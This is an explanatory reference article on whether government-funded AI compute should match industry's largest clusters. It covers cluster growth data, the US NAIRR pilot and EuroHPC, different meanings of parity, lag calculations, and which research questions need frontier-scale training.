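# Whether publicly funded AI compute should match industry's largest clusters

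## Frontier clusters, public compute and the gap between them

Publicly funded AI compute is computing power that governments wholly or mainly pay for, used to train and run artificial intelligence. Its users are mostly university researchers and public laboratories. Governments have bought supercomputers for science for decades, and as late as 2023 a US government laboratory had the largest known machine suited to training AI models. Companies have since built far larger ones. By November 2026 the biggest of them had about 300 times the computing power that the main US programme for academic AI research could offer in 2025. Universities, along with some officials and AI researchers, want governments to narrow that gap, and some want them to close it.

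### Chips, clusters and training runs

A modern AI model is a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set during training. In the first stage of training a language model, a program gives the model a passage of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual word, and slightly adjusts the parameters to improve the prediction. It does this across trillions of words. Almost all of the work consists of multiplying large grids of numbers, and most of those multiplications are independent of one another, so an AI chip can do thousands of them at the same time. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at a precision common in training.

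One chip is nowhere near enough. Developers wire thousands of them into a cluster, with a network fast enough for all the chips to work on the same model and keep exchanging their updates to it. The amount of arithmetic in a training run, counted in FLOP (single operations on decimal numbers), is then a product of four things:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × share of that peak achieved × seconds of training

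Colossus, the cluster that Elon Musk's xAI built in Memphis, had 200,000 chips in March 2025 and a combined peak of about 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) assumes that training achieves 40% of peak on average. At that rate, a hundred-day training run on all of Colossus would use about 7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which would take a single H100 about 55,000 years.

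Clusters contain different chips, so they are usually compared in H100-equivalents. In *AI Chip Owners*, the research institute Epoch AI calculates these by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. One Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. Comparisons in this unit are approximate because it ignores memory and networking, which can matter as much as arithmetic speed for some jobs.

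Running a trained model is called inference. The model's parameters stay fixed, and one answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in training. But popular models answer many questions, and newer ones also spend extra computation on hard problems before replying. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's 2025 compute at roughly half for inference and half for research and training. Inference can also run on scattered machines, because separate groups of chips can serve separate users. A large training run is harder to scatter, although Google and OpenAI have reportedly spread some of theirs over several sites.

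Training compute matters to the argument over public funding because more of it has tended to produce more capable models. A model with more parameters can capture more of the regularities in its data, but it needs more data to learn them. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each word-sized piece of text, so doubling both the model and the data requires four times as much compute. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI showed that when model size, data and compute grow together, the model's error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve, by a similar proportion for each tenfold increase in compute. Skill at a particular task, such as writing software, follows this curve more loosely, and better algorithms can deliver the same skill with less compute. Developers have nevertheless invested in more compute on the expectation that the curve will continue. Pilz and colleagues estimate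 that the compute used to train notable models has grown four to five times a year since 2010.

### How companies overtook governments

No official register of AI clusters exists, so Pilz and colleagues built a dataset from company announcements, supercomputer rankings and systematic web searches. They counted a machine if it stood on one campus, contained chips suited to AI, and had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system when it came into service. About 500 machines from 2019 to early 2025 qualified. They classed a machine as private if a company owned it, public if a government or university did, and mixed if both sectors owned it or a government had paid more than a quarter of the cost of a private project. The private share of total performance rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60% to about 15%.

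Those percentages come from a dataset that the researchers estimate covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so one additional large system could change the totals noticeably. Coverage is also uneven, with about half of Meta's capacity included and none of Apple's. Governments publicise their machines and companies often hide theirs, so most of the missing capacity is probably private, and the true shift may be larger than the recorded one.

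The same source tracks the leading single machine over time, which shows more clearly when the change happened. The table adds Epoch AI's latest estimate for 2026 to those figures.

| Date | Largest known AI system | Owner | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Summit | US Department of Energy | 3,500 |
| June 2021 | Sunway OceanLight | Chinese state supercomputing centre | 6,000 |
| June 2022 | Frontier | US Department of Energy | 14,600 |
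| June 2024 | GenAI cluster | Meta | 24,600 |
| March 2025 | Colossus | xAI | 200,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 |

Summit and Frontier were built for general scientific work, for climate models and nuclear physics as much as for AI. Around 2020, companies began to find commercial uses for large models such as OpenAI's GPT-3. Better models attracted users and investors, whose money bought larger clusters, which trained better models. Public budgets had no similar feedback loop. Frontier and El Capitan, the most expensive government machines in the dataset, cost about $600 million each, while the hardware in Colossus cost an estimated $7 billion. Governments also tend to build a few machines for research, while a large technology company may build dozens, partly to serve its customers.

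Leading public systems grew by a factor of 1.9 a year between 2019 and March 2025, while leading company systems grew by a factor of 2.7, so the ratio between the two doubled about every two years. Epoch AI finds almost the same divergence for the whole installed stock, which grew by a factor of 1.8 a year in the public sector and 2.7 in the private sector. In March 2025 the largest known public machine, El Capitan at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had 22% of the performance of Colossus. Even that figure overstates the compute available to university researchers, since the laboratory uses El Capitan chiefly for nuclear-weapons work.

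Industry has since accelerated. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta each holding it for a time. The current leader is Colossus 2, owned by SpaceXAI, which was formed when SpaceX bought xAI. The site was cleared land in February 2025 and had reached 946 megawatts of IT power (the electrical capacity of the computing hardware, excluding cooling) by mid-June 2026. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates the capital cost to that point at $35.8 billion. Epoch AI's capacity estimate was unchanged in September, but by late November it had risen to 1,246 megawatts and 1.475 million H100-equivalents. El Capitan's capacity would be about 3% of that.

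These are outsiders' estimates, based on satellite images, permits and company filings. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) reports that about four times in five, the power estimate falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. It matters more for the argument over public compute that operators divide their data centres among customers, experiments and inference, so a site's capacity does not all go to one training run. Pilz and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2025 the largest company clusters had about ten times the performance needed for the largest training runs of the day.

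Ownership of the total stock is concentrated as well. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the total, while all Chinese owners together had just over 5%. That leaves under a quarter for everyone else, including smaller cloud companies, xAI, and every government and university outside China. These figures come mainly from chip sales and company accounts, so they provide a check on the earlier dataset of known machines, and they support the same conclusion.

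OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute from cloud companies instead of owning it. Epoch AI estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic to about 1.2 million. Governments and universities could in principle rent compute too, but Pilz and colleagues note that renting more than a few thousand chips, even for a short period, can cost more than academic researchers can afford.

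### The call for public compute

Academics warned about the gap when it was much smaller than it is now. In March 2020 John Etchemendy and Fei-Fei Li, the directors of Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, proposed a national research cloud, a partnership in which the US government would give university researchers affordable access to large-scale computing and to government data. Congress responded in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which provided for a task force to study and plan a National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, or NAIRR (pronounced "nair"). The National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of American university research, led the task force together with the White House science office.

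The task force began work in June 2021 and held 11 public meetings. Its final report, in January 2023, recommended a shared system of computing, data, training and user support at a cost of $2.6 billion over six years. NSF argued that students and researchers outside well-funded companies and universities could not pursue the most advanced AI work. The plan aimed to let more people do AI research and did not propose a single public machine to rival the largest private ones.

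Nagar and Eaves (2025), in *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*, give the economic reasoning behind such schemes. Scientific knowledge is a public good, meaning that it is hard to exclude people from using it and one person's use leaves no less for others. Its producers therefore capture little of its value, and governments pay for much of it through grants. Nagar and Eaves argue that if AI compute has become necessary for producing that knowledge, the case for funding the knowledge extends to the compute. This reasoning is sound, but it doesn't establish how much compute to fund. It could justify a thousand chips or a million, depending on how much science each additional chip yields.

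The United States has built little public AI compute so far. The NAIRR pilot opened in January 2024 with far less money than the task force had recommended. It pools time on government supercomputers with cloud credits and other donations from companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia, and researchers apply for a share. In August 2025, Nagar and Eaves put the total at about 3.77 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second, or roughly 5,000 H100s. The largest company site at that time had about 300,000 H100-equivalents. If the programme could have joined all its capacity together and given it to one project for a hundred days, the run would have used about 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at 40% of peak, around a fiftieth of the hypothetical run on Colossus. In practice, the capacity sits on many separate machines, and many projects share it.

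The pilot has nonetheless attracted more than 800 research projects and over 25 private-sector partners, according to NSF. On 1 September 2026 the agency announced a NAIRR Operations Center, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center leads in collaboration with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The centre will run the national portal, coordinate the organisations that contribute computing and data, and train users. Contributors will still have to supply the chips. NSF gave no budget for the centre in its announcement.

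The programme also has a limited legal basis. The 2020 Act created the task force but not the resource. An executive order of October 2023 directed NSF to start the pilot. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, though his administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported the NAIRR. Members of Congress introduced the CREATE AI Act, which would establish the NAIRR in statute, in 2023 and again in 2025. Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* describes the pilot, once due to expire in January 2026, as now becoming a permanent part of NSF's work. That permanence depends on the agency's priorities and yearly budget, which can both change quickly. From April 2025, NSF cancelled many research grants it had already awarded, including some for work on AI.

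Europe has spent more and organised its spending differently. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the European Union and participating countries buy and share supercomputers, has a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027. Academic researchers can apply for free computing time, and companies can take part if they publish their results. Since late 2024 EuroHPC has been adding "AI factories", supercomputing centres that support start-ups as well as scientists, and the EU plans much larger "gigafactories". Even so, EuroHPC's seven-year budget is well under a quarter of the estimated cost of Colossus 2 by mid-2026.

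A much more ambitious proposal is for governments to pay for compute on the scale that companies use to train their most capable models. Its supporters are mainly academic researchers who cannot afford the experiments that companies run, people who want someone other than the developers to be able to examine frontier systems, and advocates of models built for public purposes rather than for profit. Some opponents object to the expense, or doubt that public agencies can build such machines before they are out of date. Others work on AI safety and fear that another organisation able to train frontier models would add to the danger. Not everyone who finds the present programmes inadequate wants parity with industry. Nagar and Eaves, who judge the NAIRR too small for American universities, ask for national facilities that researchers can use regularly, which a country could provide with far less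 compute than Colossus 2 has.

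## What parity would mean

Public compute can match industry's in the size of the largest cluster, the total stock of chips, the largest training run, the capability of the resulting models, or what researchers outside the companies can use. A government could match industry on one of these measures and remain far behind on the rest.

### Five kinds of parity

| Kind of parity | What has to be equal |
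|---|---|
| Cluster | The largest public cluster and the largest company cluster |
| Stock | All public AI compute and all company AI compute |
| Training run | The most compute that a public project and a company can each put into one model |
| Capability | The performance of the best public model and the best company model |
| Access | The compute available to a researcher outside the companies and to one inside them |

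SpaceXAI owns the largest known cluster, but Google owns far more compute in total, spread over many sites. A government could likewise fund dozens of medium-sized centres, none of them able to train a frontier model. The difference between cluster size and total compute may matter less in future. Pilz and colleagues project that, if trends up to 2025 continue, the leading cluster of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. They expect companies to move towards training across several sites because that much power is hard to find in one place. A developer's total compute would then be a better guide to what it can train than the size of its largest campus.

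Matching industry's largest training runs takes less hardware than matching its largest clusters. The largest company clusters had about ten times the performance that the largest runs needed, so a public cluster a tenth of the size could have matched those runs if one project had it to itself. A smaller cluster can also do the same total computation by running for longer, although the model's design will have aged by the time the run ends. However, the tenfold figure leaves out the experiments developers do to settle the design before the final run. A public team with only enough compute for the final run would have to get its design from somebody else.

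Capability parity is measured by comparing finished models. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single index. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 on it in August 2025, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored about 159 in March 2026. A public model released that March with a score of 150 would have been seven months behind OpenAI. A government would not need to own any chips to reach capability parity, since OpenAI and Anthropic reached the frontier while renting nearly all of theirs.

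Access can lag behind all the other kinds of parity. El Capitan is one of the largest public machines, but a university biologist can do almost nothing with it, because nuclear-weapons work comes first. Conversely, if companies gave outsiders enough time on their clusters, outsiders could have access parity without any public machine.

### Who pays, owns, operates and decides

Every cluster has a funder, an owner, an operator and someone who decides who may use it. In a traditional government laboratory, the state fills all four roles. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (2024) describes public compute as state provision of computing resources, long familiar from weather forecasting. But "provision" can mean building a machine or paying to use someone else's, and newer schemes divide the roles in many ways.

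When Microsoft donates cloud credits to the NAIRR pilot, it pays for, owns and operates the compute, while the programme selects the projects. Those credits widen access, but they are not publicly funded compute. Nagar and Eaves report that in China, supercomputers at the state-run Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen trained some of the commercial Pangu models of Huawei, a private company. The UK government has set some priorities in advance by guaranteeing dedicated access in its compute roadmap for its Sovereign AI Unit and for the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. Without such a guarantee, a public body that examines AI systems would have to compete for time with scientists across the country.

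The kind of parity a government gets from a large cluster depends on how it shares the machine. Suppose it builds a cluster of 200,000 chips, equal to the industry leader's, and divides it evenly among 2,000 research groups. The government has cluster parity, but each group gets only 100 chips, too few to train anything near the frontier. If it instead reserves the whole cluster for a single hundred-day run, it gets training-run parity but shuts out the other groups for more than a quarter of the year.

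If the state pays 30% of the cost of a company's cluster, Pilz and colleagues would class the cluster as mixed, because their threshold is 25%. It would not count as "publicly funded" if that term covers only compute that government wholly or mainly pays for. Under either definition, whether the public can use the cluster depends on the contract. If the contract reserves no hours for researchers, the payment is simply industrial support. Reserving 10% of the hours would give the public the equivalent of a tenth of the cluster.

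Renting raises the opposite problem. A government that rented 200,000 H100s for three months could, at 40% of peak throughput, complete a training run of about 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, close to the hundred-day run on Colossus described earlier. It would have training-run parity until the lease ended, and then it would have a model but no chips. A dataset of owners would not count the rented chips as the government's. The plan's main weakness is that three months might cover the final run but not the experiments leading up to it.

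A sovereign wealth fund, which invests money on behalf of a state, might also buy a fifth of a data centre. The fund would receive part of the rent, but the tenants would still decide what the chips compute. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) distinguishes legal sovereignty, meaning jurisdiction and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, which depends on the ability to see, control and reliably run the computing, network and energy systems. The fund would have partial legal sovereignty but no operational sovereignty. Its stake would contribute to a useful kind of parity only if the agreement included computing time.

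### The gap measured in years

A ratio between two clusters is hard to interpret when both are growing. The lag, meaning the time since industry's leading cluster was the size that the public one is now, is often more informative. Suppose that the leading cluster is R times as large as the public one and has been growing by a factor of g each year. L years ago it was smaller than it is now by a factor of g<sup>L</sup>. It was equal to today's public cluster when g<sup>L</sup> = R, and taking logarithms of both sides gives

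L = ln(R) / ln(g)

The NAIRR pilot has the capacity of roughly 5,000 chips, and Colossus has 200,000, or 40 times as many. Pilz and colleagues found that leading AI systems of all owners grew 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the pilot lags Colossus by ln(40) / ln(2.5) = 3.69 / 0.92, or about four years. The historical record is consistent with this estimate. In early 2021, four years before Colossus reached 200,000 chips, the capacity of the world's leading system was somewhere between Summit's 3,500 H100-equivalents and OceanLight's 6,000.

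The formula is less reliable over short periods because clusters grow in jumps. El Capitan had 22% of the performance of Colossus in March 2025, which gives a lag of about 1.6 years under the formula. But the largest known company cluster in June 2024 was smaller than El Capitan, so the true lag was under nine months. The result also depends heavily on g. Colossus 2 has about 295 times the NAIRR pilot's 2025 capacity, which gives a lag of 6.2 years if the leader grows 2.5-fold a year. If the leader doubles every seven months, as the record for a single site has done recently, the lag is 4.8 years, because a faster-growing leader takes less time to grow 295-fold.

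A government can also use the formula in reverse, by choosing an acceptable lag and working out how large a cluster it would need.

| Lag behind the leading cluster | Size needed if the leader grows 2.5-fold a year | Size needed if the leader doubles every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 40% of the leader | 30% |
| 2 years | 16% | 9% |
| 3 years | 6% | 3% |
| 4 years | 3% | 1% |

Much of the hardware, and therefore much of the expense, is needed to match industry's largest clusters rather than trail them by a year or two. A government that needs only the scale industry had three years ago can manage with a small fraction of the hardware in today's leading cluster.

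To keep any lag from growing, however, a government would have to keep buying compute. If it bought a cluster equal to the leader's and then bought nothing more, it would be one year behind after one year. Between 2019 and 2025, leading company systems grew 2.7-fold a year and leading public ones 1.9-fold, so the ratio between them grew 1.42-fold a year (2.7 / 1.9) and doubled about every two years. Industry took about eight months to grow 1.9-fold (ln 1.9 / ln 2.7 = 0.65 of a year), so the public sector fell roughly four months further behind each year.

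### Why equal chips need not give equal models

Compute determines how many calculations a training run performs. How much those calculations improve the model depends on the training methods and the data, and the leading companies publish little about either.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much compute such knowledge can save. They took a published training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better models and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. These gains were largely independent, so they multiply, and a team with the knowledge of 2019 would have needed about 44 times as many chips as one with the knowledge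 of 2025 to reach the same score. The largest runs in the experiment used only 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, and Patel and Han warn that careful selection of data may help large models less. They also think many model improvements were valuable mainly because they made very large runs possible.

Teams working at the same time can differ by as much. Magic, a company that develops coding models, reports in *&gt;10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, with about a fiftieth of the compute. The saving ranged from about 21-fold on mathematics papers to 127-fold on worked solutions to mathematical problems, and came from tens of changes to the model's architecture, training procedure and data. Magic focused on software and AI research and gave less priority to subjects such as local news, so the saving would not extend to every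 use. Still, a factor of fifty is larger than the 40-fold gap between the NAIRR pilot and Colossus. A public laboratory could match industry's chips and still produce a clearly worse model if its methods were ordinary, or might need far fewer chips if its methods were excellent.

The best evidence on the leading companies comes from OpenAI. In November 2026, its chief scientist published a record of how well the company's base models predict unseen text (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). A base model has been through pretraining, the stage of learning to predict text, but not the later stages. The measure, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each word or word fragment that actually came next in the test text (Raschka 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that always gave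 the correct continuation a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and at 60% its loss would be 0.51.

OpenAI measured the loss of its models since GPT-3.5 on code from its own software. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), published by the AI evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The typical probability given to the correct continuation rose by about 2% a year at the slower rate and about 17% a year at the faster one.

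How much of this drop a public laboratory could reproduce with the same chips depends on what caused it. Raschka points out that OpenAI's chart plots loss against time without showing how much compute each model took. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, along with larger runs. If the larger runs account for most of the drop, a public laboratory with equal compute could reproduce much of it. If the research does, the laboratory would remain near the level of OpenAI's earlier models until it had done similar research itself. The size of the drop is also in some doubt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. He doubts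 that it is, but notes that OpenAI acknowledges having used little test data.

Loss also does not measure the effects of training after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. A public team that matched a company's pretraining could therefore still be a generation behind.

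Some of the missing knowledge is hard to learn without large clusters. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes training methods whose benefit grows with the size of the run. In his invented example, a method saves a tenth of the compute at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP but makes a run four times as efficient at 10<sup>25</sup>. A university group confined to small runs might reasonably discard it. Magic found the converse, that many changes which improve tiny models do nothing for big ones. This favours large-scale public compute, because a laboratory with a frontier cluster could gradually learn what works there, but it would need experienced staff. Magic's early attempts to scale up kept failing in various ways until the team built stable systems and tracked down its bugs, and Pilz and colleagues note that research staff account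 for a substantial and growing share of the cost of frontier development.

Companies also use their own models to do research, sometimes before anyone else can use them. OpenAI's loss chart includes an internal model ahead of every model the company has released. Anthropic has said that its contributors now merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly &gt;2x* (Kwa, 2026) argues from this figure that coding agents alone make the company's individual researchers more than twice as productive. The effect on the pace of progress is disputed. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous thread begun in 2024, observes that OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain the earlier change, and both changes would fit the companies' adoption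 of large-scale reinforcement learning at different times. If Kwa is right, a public laboratory could get part of the same benefit by paying for released models, but its tools would always be weaker than those of the companies it was trying to match.

Capability parity is also hard to check. Pachocki acknowledges that loss figures from different developers are difficult to compare, although Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. A government would need something like this, as well as tests of practical tasks, to know how far behind its model was.

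### The parity that each argument requires

None of the main arguments for public compute requires the largest cluster for its own sake. Academic science mostly requires giving many researchers access to moderate amounts of compute. Matching industry's largest training runs matters only for questions that researchers cannot answer with smaller models.

Independent oversight also depends on access, mainly to the companies' models and records. An inspector needs permission to study a model and enough compute to run it many times. Training-run parity would matter if the inspector had to repeat a company's training or build a comparable model to understand the original.

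The argument for public-interest models is about capability. People will judge a medical or legal assistant by how well it works, not by the hardware behind it, so the argument requires parity only where a model somewhat behind the best would be inadequate. Unlike the other two arguments, it may also require a large stock of chips, because a public model is trained once per version but serving it to millions of people takes computing power every day. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for inference.

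## Which scientific questions need frontier-scale compute

The scientific case for matching industry's largest clusters depends on three claims. Researchers can answer some important questions only by training models at frontier scale. The companies that can afford to train at that scale will not publish the answers. If governments paid for the compute, researchers would find the answers and publish them. Anyone who rejects one of these claims has no scientific reason to want a public frontier cluster.

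*Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao et al., 2024), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, argues that universities must take part in frontier research. Academics invented nearly all of AI's core technologies, often by following ideas with no immediate commercial use, yet no university can now build a frontier system. *The Case for Public AI Infrastructure*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, suggests that the leading companies have already secretly tried most of the ideas academics try, often at larger scale, and that public research should at least keep pace with them. But it also suggests that the NAIRR, at the $2.6 billion its task force proposed, would provide what open AI research needs. That is about 7% of the estimated cost of Colossus 2 by mid-2026, so even people who want public research to keep pace may not want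 public compute to match industry's largest clusters.

### From small models to full training runs

Theoretical work often needs almost no compute, and many practical inventions have needed only a little. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He estimated how much compute the experiments in each improvement's original paper had used. About half would have been possible on eight H100s, and about half with no more computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model. The 36 include the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, which Google researchers developed in 2017 on a single machine with eight chips. All the training runs in their paper add up to about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, which one H100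 could do in 28 hours at 40% of its peak speed.

Barnett's estimates leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, and anything that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic invented and kept private. Total compute grew about 2.5-fold a year among improvements that took a significant amount of it. If that continues, the median improvement in this group will take 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by 2028, on hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. Few university departments could supply that, but Barnett puts it at between a tenth and a hundredth of what companies used for frontier training in 2025.

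A quarter of the improvements used very little computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and their inventors only had to run them briefly. Some still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, which saves memory by dividing a model's training data structures among chips, took hardware equal to about 50 H100s. Researchers doing this sort of work need a large machine for a day, and a year on a small one would not be a substitute.

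Researchers can study other questions using models that somebody has already paid to train. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can measure its behaviour, examine its internal workings or train it further on new data. This kind of research grew quickly after Google released BERT, a language model, in 2018. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) counted the papers that studied BERT and its relatives at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. The number more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, or about 3% of the conference's papers.

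Large open-weight models still need a fair amount of hardware. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes of memory. An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes, so a researcher needs at least 13 of them just to load the model, and several times more to retrain all of it. That is far more than most academics have, but a tiny fraction of a frontier cluster.

Open weights are less helpful for finding out why a model turned out as it did. A downloaded model is the result of one training history, usually with undisclosed data. To learn whether an ability came from the data, the architecture or the training objective, a researcher has to train several models that differ in only one of these. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun et al., 2024) gives the example of CLIP, an OpenAI model that connects images with text. Researchers at first attributed CLIP's success largely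 to its training objective, which rewards matching each image to its own caption. About three years later, controlled experiments showed that the objective mattered less than they had thought. Khandelwal and colleagues think the field settled on one approach too early because academics could not afford such experiments. The example supports giving universities more compute, but comparing training objectives does not require building the largest model.

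The questions that seem to need a full frontier run are about effects that may not exist at smaller scales. Very large runs can become unstable in new ways. A method's benefit may keep growing with scale or disappear. New abilities may emerge during pretraining or long periods of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is a partial exception, since a researcher can start from an open-weight model and pay only for the additional training. That training used to be much cheaper than pretraining, but Barnett warns that this may change as companies spend more on it.

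### How extrapolation works and where it fails

If small runs predicted large ones perfectly, nobody would need a frontier cluster for research. In a scaling study, researchers train a series of small models, measure the error of each, fit a curve to the results, and extend the curve to sizes they cannot afford. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the most widely used formula:

loss = e + a/N<sup>α</sup> + b/D<sup>β</sup>

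N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. The constant e is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is not perfectly predictable. Researchers estimate e, a, b, α and β from the small runs.

Suppose that data is plentiful, so the last term is negligible, and that α is 0.3. Making the model ten times larger then multiplies the middle term by 10<sup>−0.3</sup>, or about a half. If models with 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion parameters have losses of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 above the floor, the formula predicts 0.1 for 10 billion parameters and 0.05 for 100 billion. The smaller runs add relatively little compute. If each run in a series uses ten times the compute of the one before, all the runs below the largest together use only about 11% as much as the largest.

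The best-known failed extrapolation from small training runs concerns how to divide compute between a bigger model and more data. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI concluded from small runs that developers should put most additional compute into bigger models. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, a rule now known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained with it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two rules are almost equally efficient at the sizes OpenAI tested but diverge at larger ones. It estimates that by 2023 the newer rule reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7, so a developer still following the older rule would have wasted nearly three-quarters of its compute.

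This episode is weaker evidence for frontier clusters than it first appears. Later researchers traced the original mistake to using small models, leaving the parameters that convert words into numbers out of the count, and using the same warm-up period for every run, regardless of length. Anyone with a few chips could have checked the last two, so better small experiments would have removed at least some of the error.

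A method's advantage can also grow with scale, as in Davidson's hypothetical example. Gundlach and colleagues found this when comparing transformers with LSTMs, an older design that processes text one word at a time. Their models had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extended these curves to estimate that the switches to transformers and to Chinchilla scaling together account for 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. They infer that progress in algorithms has mostly benefited developers with large amounts of compute.

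If they are right, the most valuable ideas are the hardest to recognise on a small budget, which is probably the best scientific argument for large public clusters. But in their own experiment, the gap between the two designs was already widening in models that a single researcher could train, and Google's researchers had invented the better design, the transformer, with a day's worth of H100 time. Large runs were needed to exploit it and to confirm how good it was. The 88% figure is itself extrapolated a very long way from very small models.

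Extrapolation is least reliable for predicting what a model will be able to do, which is what people most want to know. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes several ways in which performance on practical tasks can depart from the smooth curve of pretraining loss. Some abilities are absent in small models and appear suddenly in larger ones. Performance on other tasks gets worse with scale, or gets worse and then recovers. In these cases, small runs lie on a different part of the curve from large ones, so their results show no sign of the change. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a literature survey that found scaling-law estimates hard to reproduce and unreliable when fitted to small models.

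Simple arithmetic can explain some sudden jumps in performance. If a task has ten steps and a model must get all of them right, a model that gets each step right half the time completes the task about once in a thousand attempts, which looks like complete failure. At 80% per step it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 60% of the time. A researcher who measured the individual steps would have seen gradual progress. But measuring steps only helps someone who already knows which ones matter, and the arithmetic would not explain a task on which larger models do worse.

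Researchers can settle some questions only by training a large model, but few of these questions require the largest one. If someone believes that an ability appears at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a run of that size will test the claim whether it happens this year or in three years, when that scale will be a small fraction of the industry's. A public cluster with 3–6% of the leader's capacity would be about three years behind. That delay is tolerable for research on how learning works, but it is a serious problem if the result is supposed to inform decisions about models already in use.

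### What companies keep to themselves

Industry's dominance of large-scale training is well documented. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) analysed 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and found that after deep learning took off in 2012, large technology firms and universities ranked in the world's top 50 increased their share of AI research while other universities lost ground. The paper attributed this shift to a "compute divide".

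To measure the divide between academia and industry, Besiroglu and colleagues selected from a dataset of about 650 notable machine-learning models those in the top quarter for training compute among models of their time. Academic laboratories produced around 65% of these in the early 2010s and around 10% in the early 2020s. Industry-only teams produced 81% in 2022. Of the 23 models released that year with more than a billion parameters, companies alone made 16 and universities alone made one. The researchers excluded models that were notable only for being widely used, because companies have more customers and including those models would have exaggerated industry's share. The trend has continued. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that industry produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024 and that Epoch AI identified none from academia.

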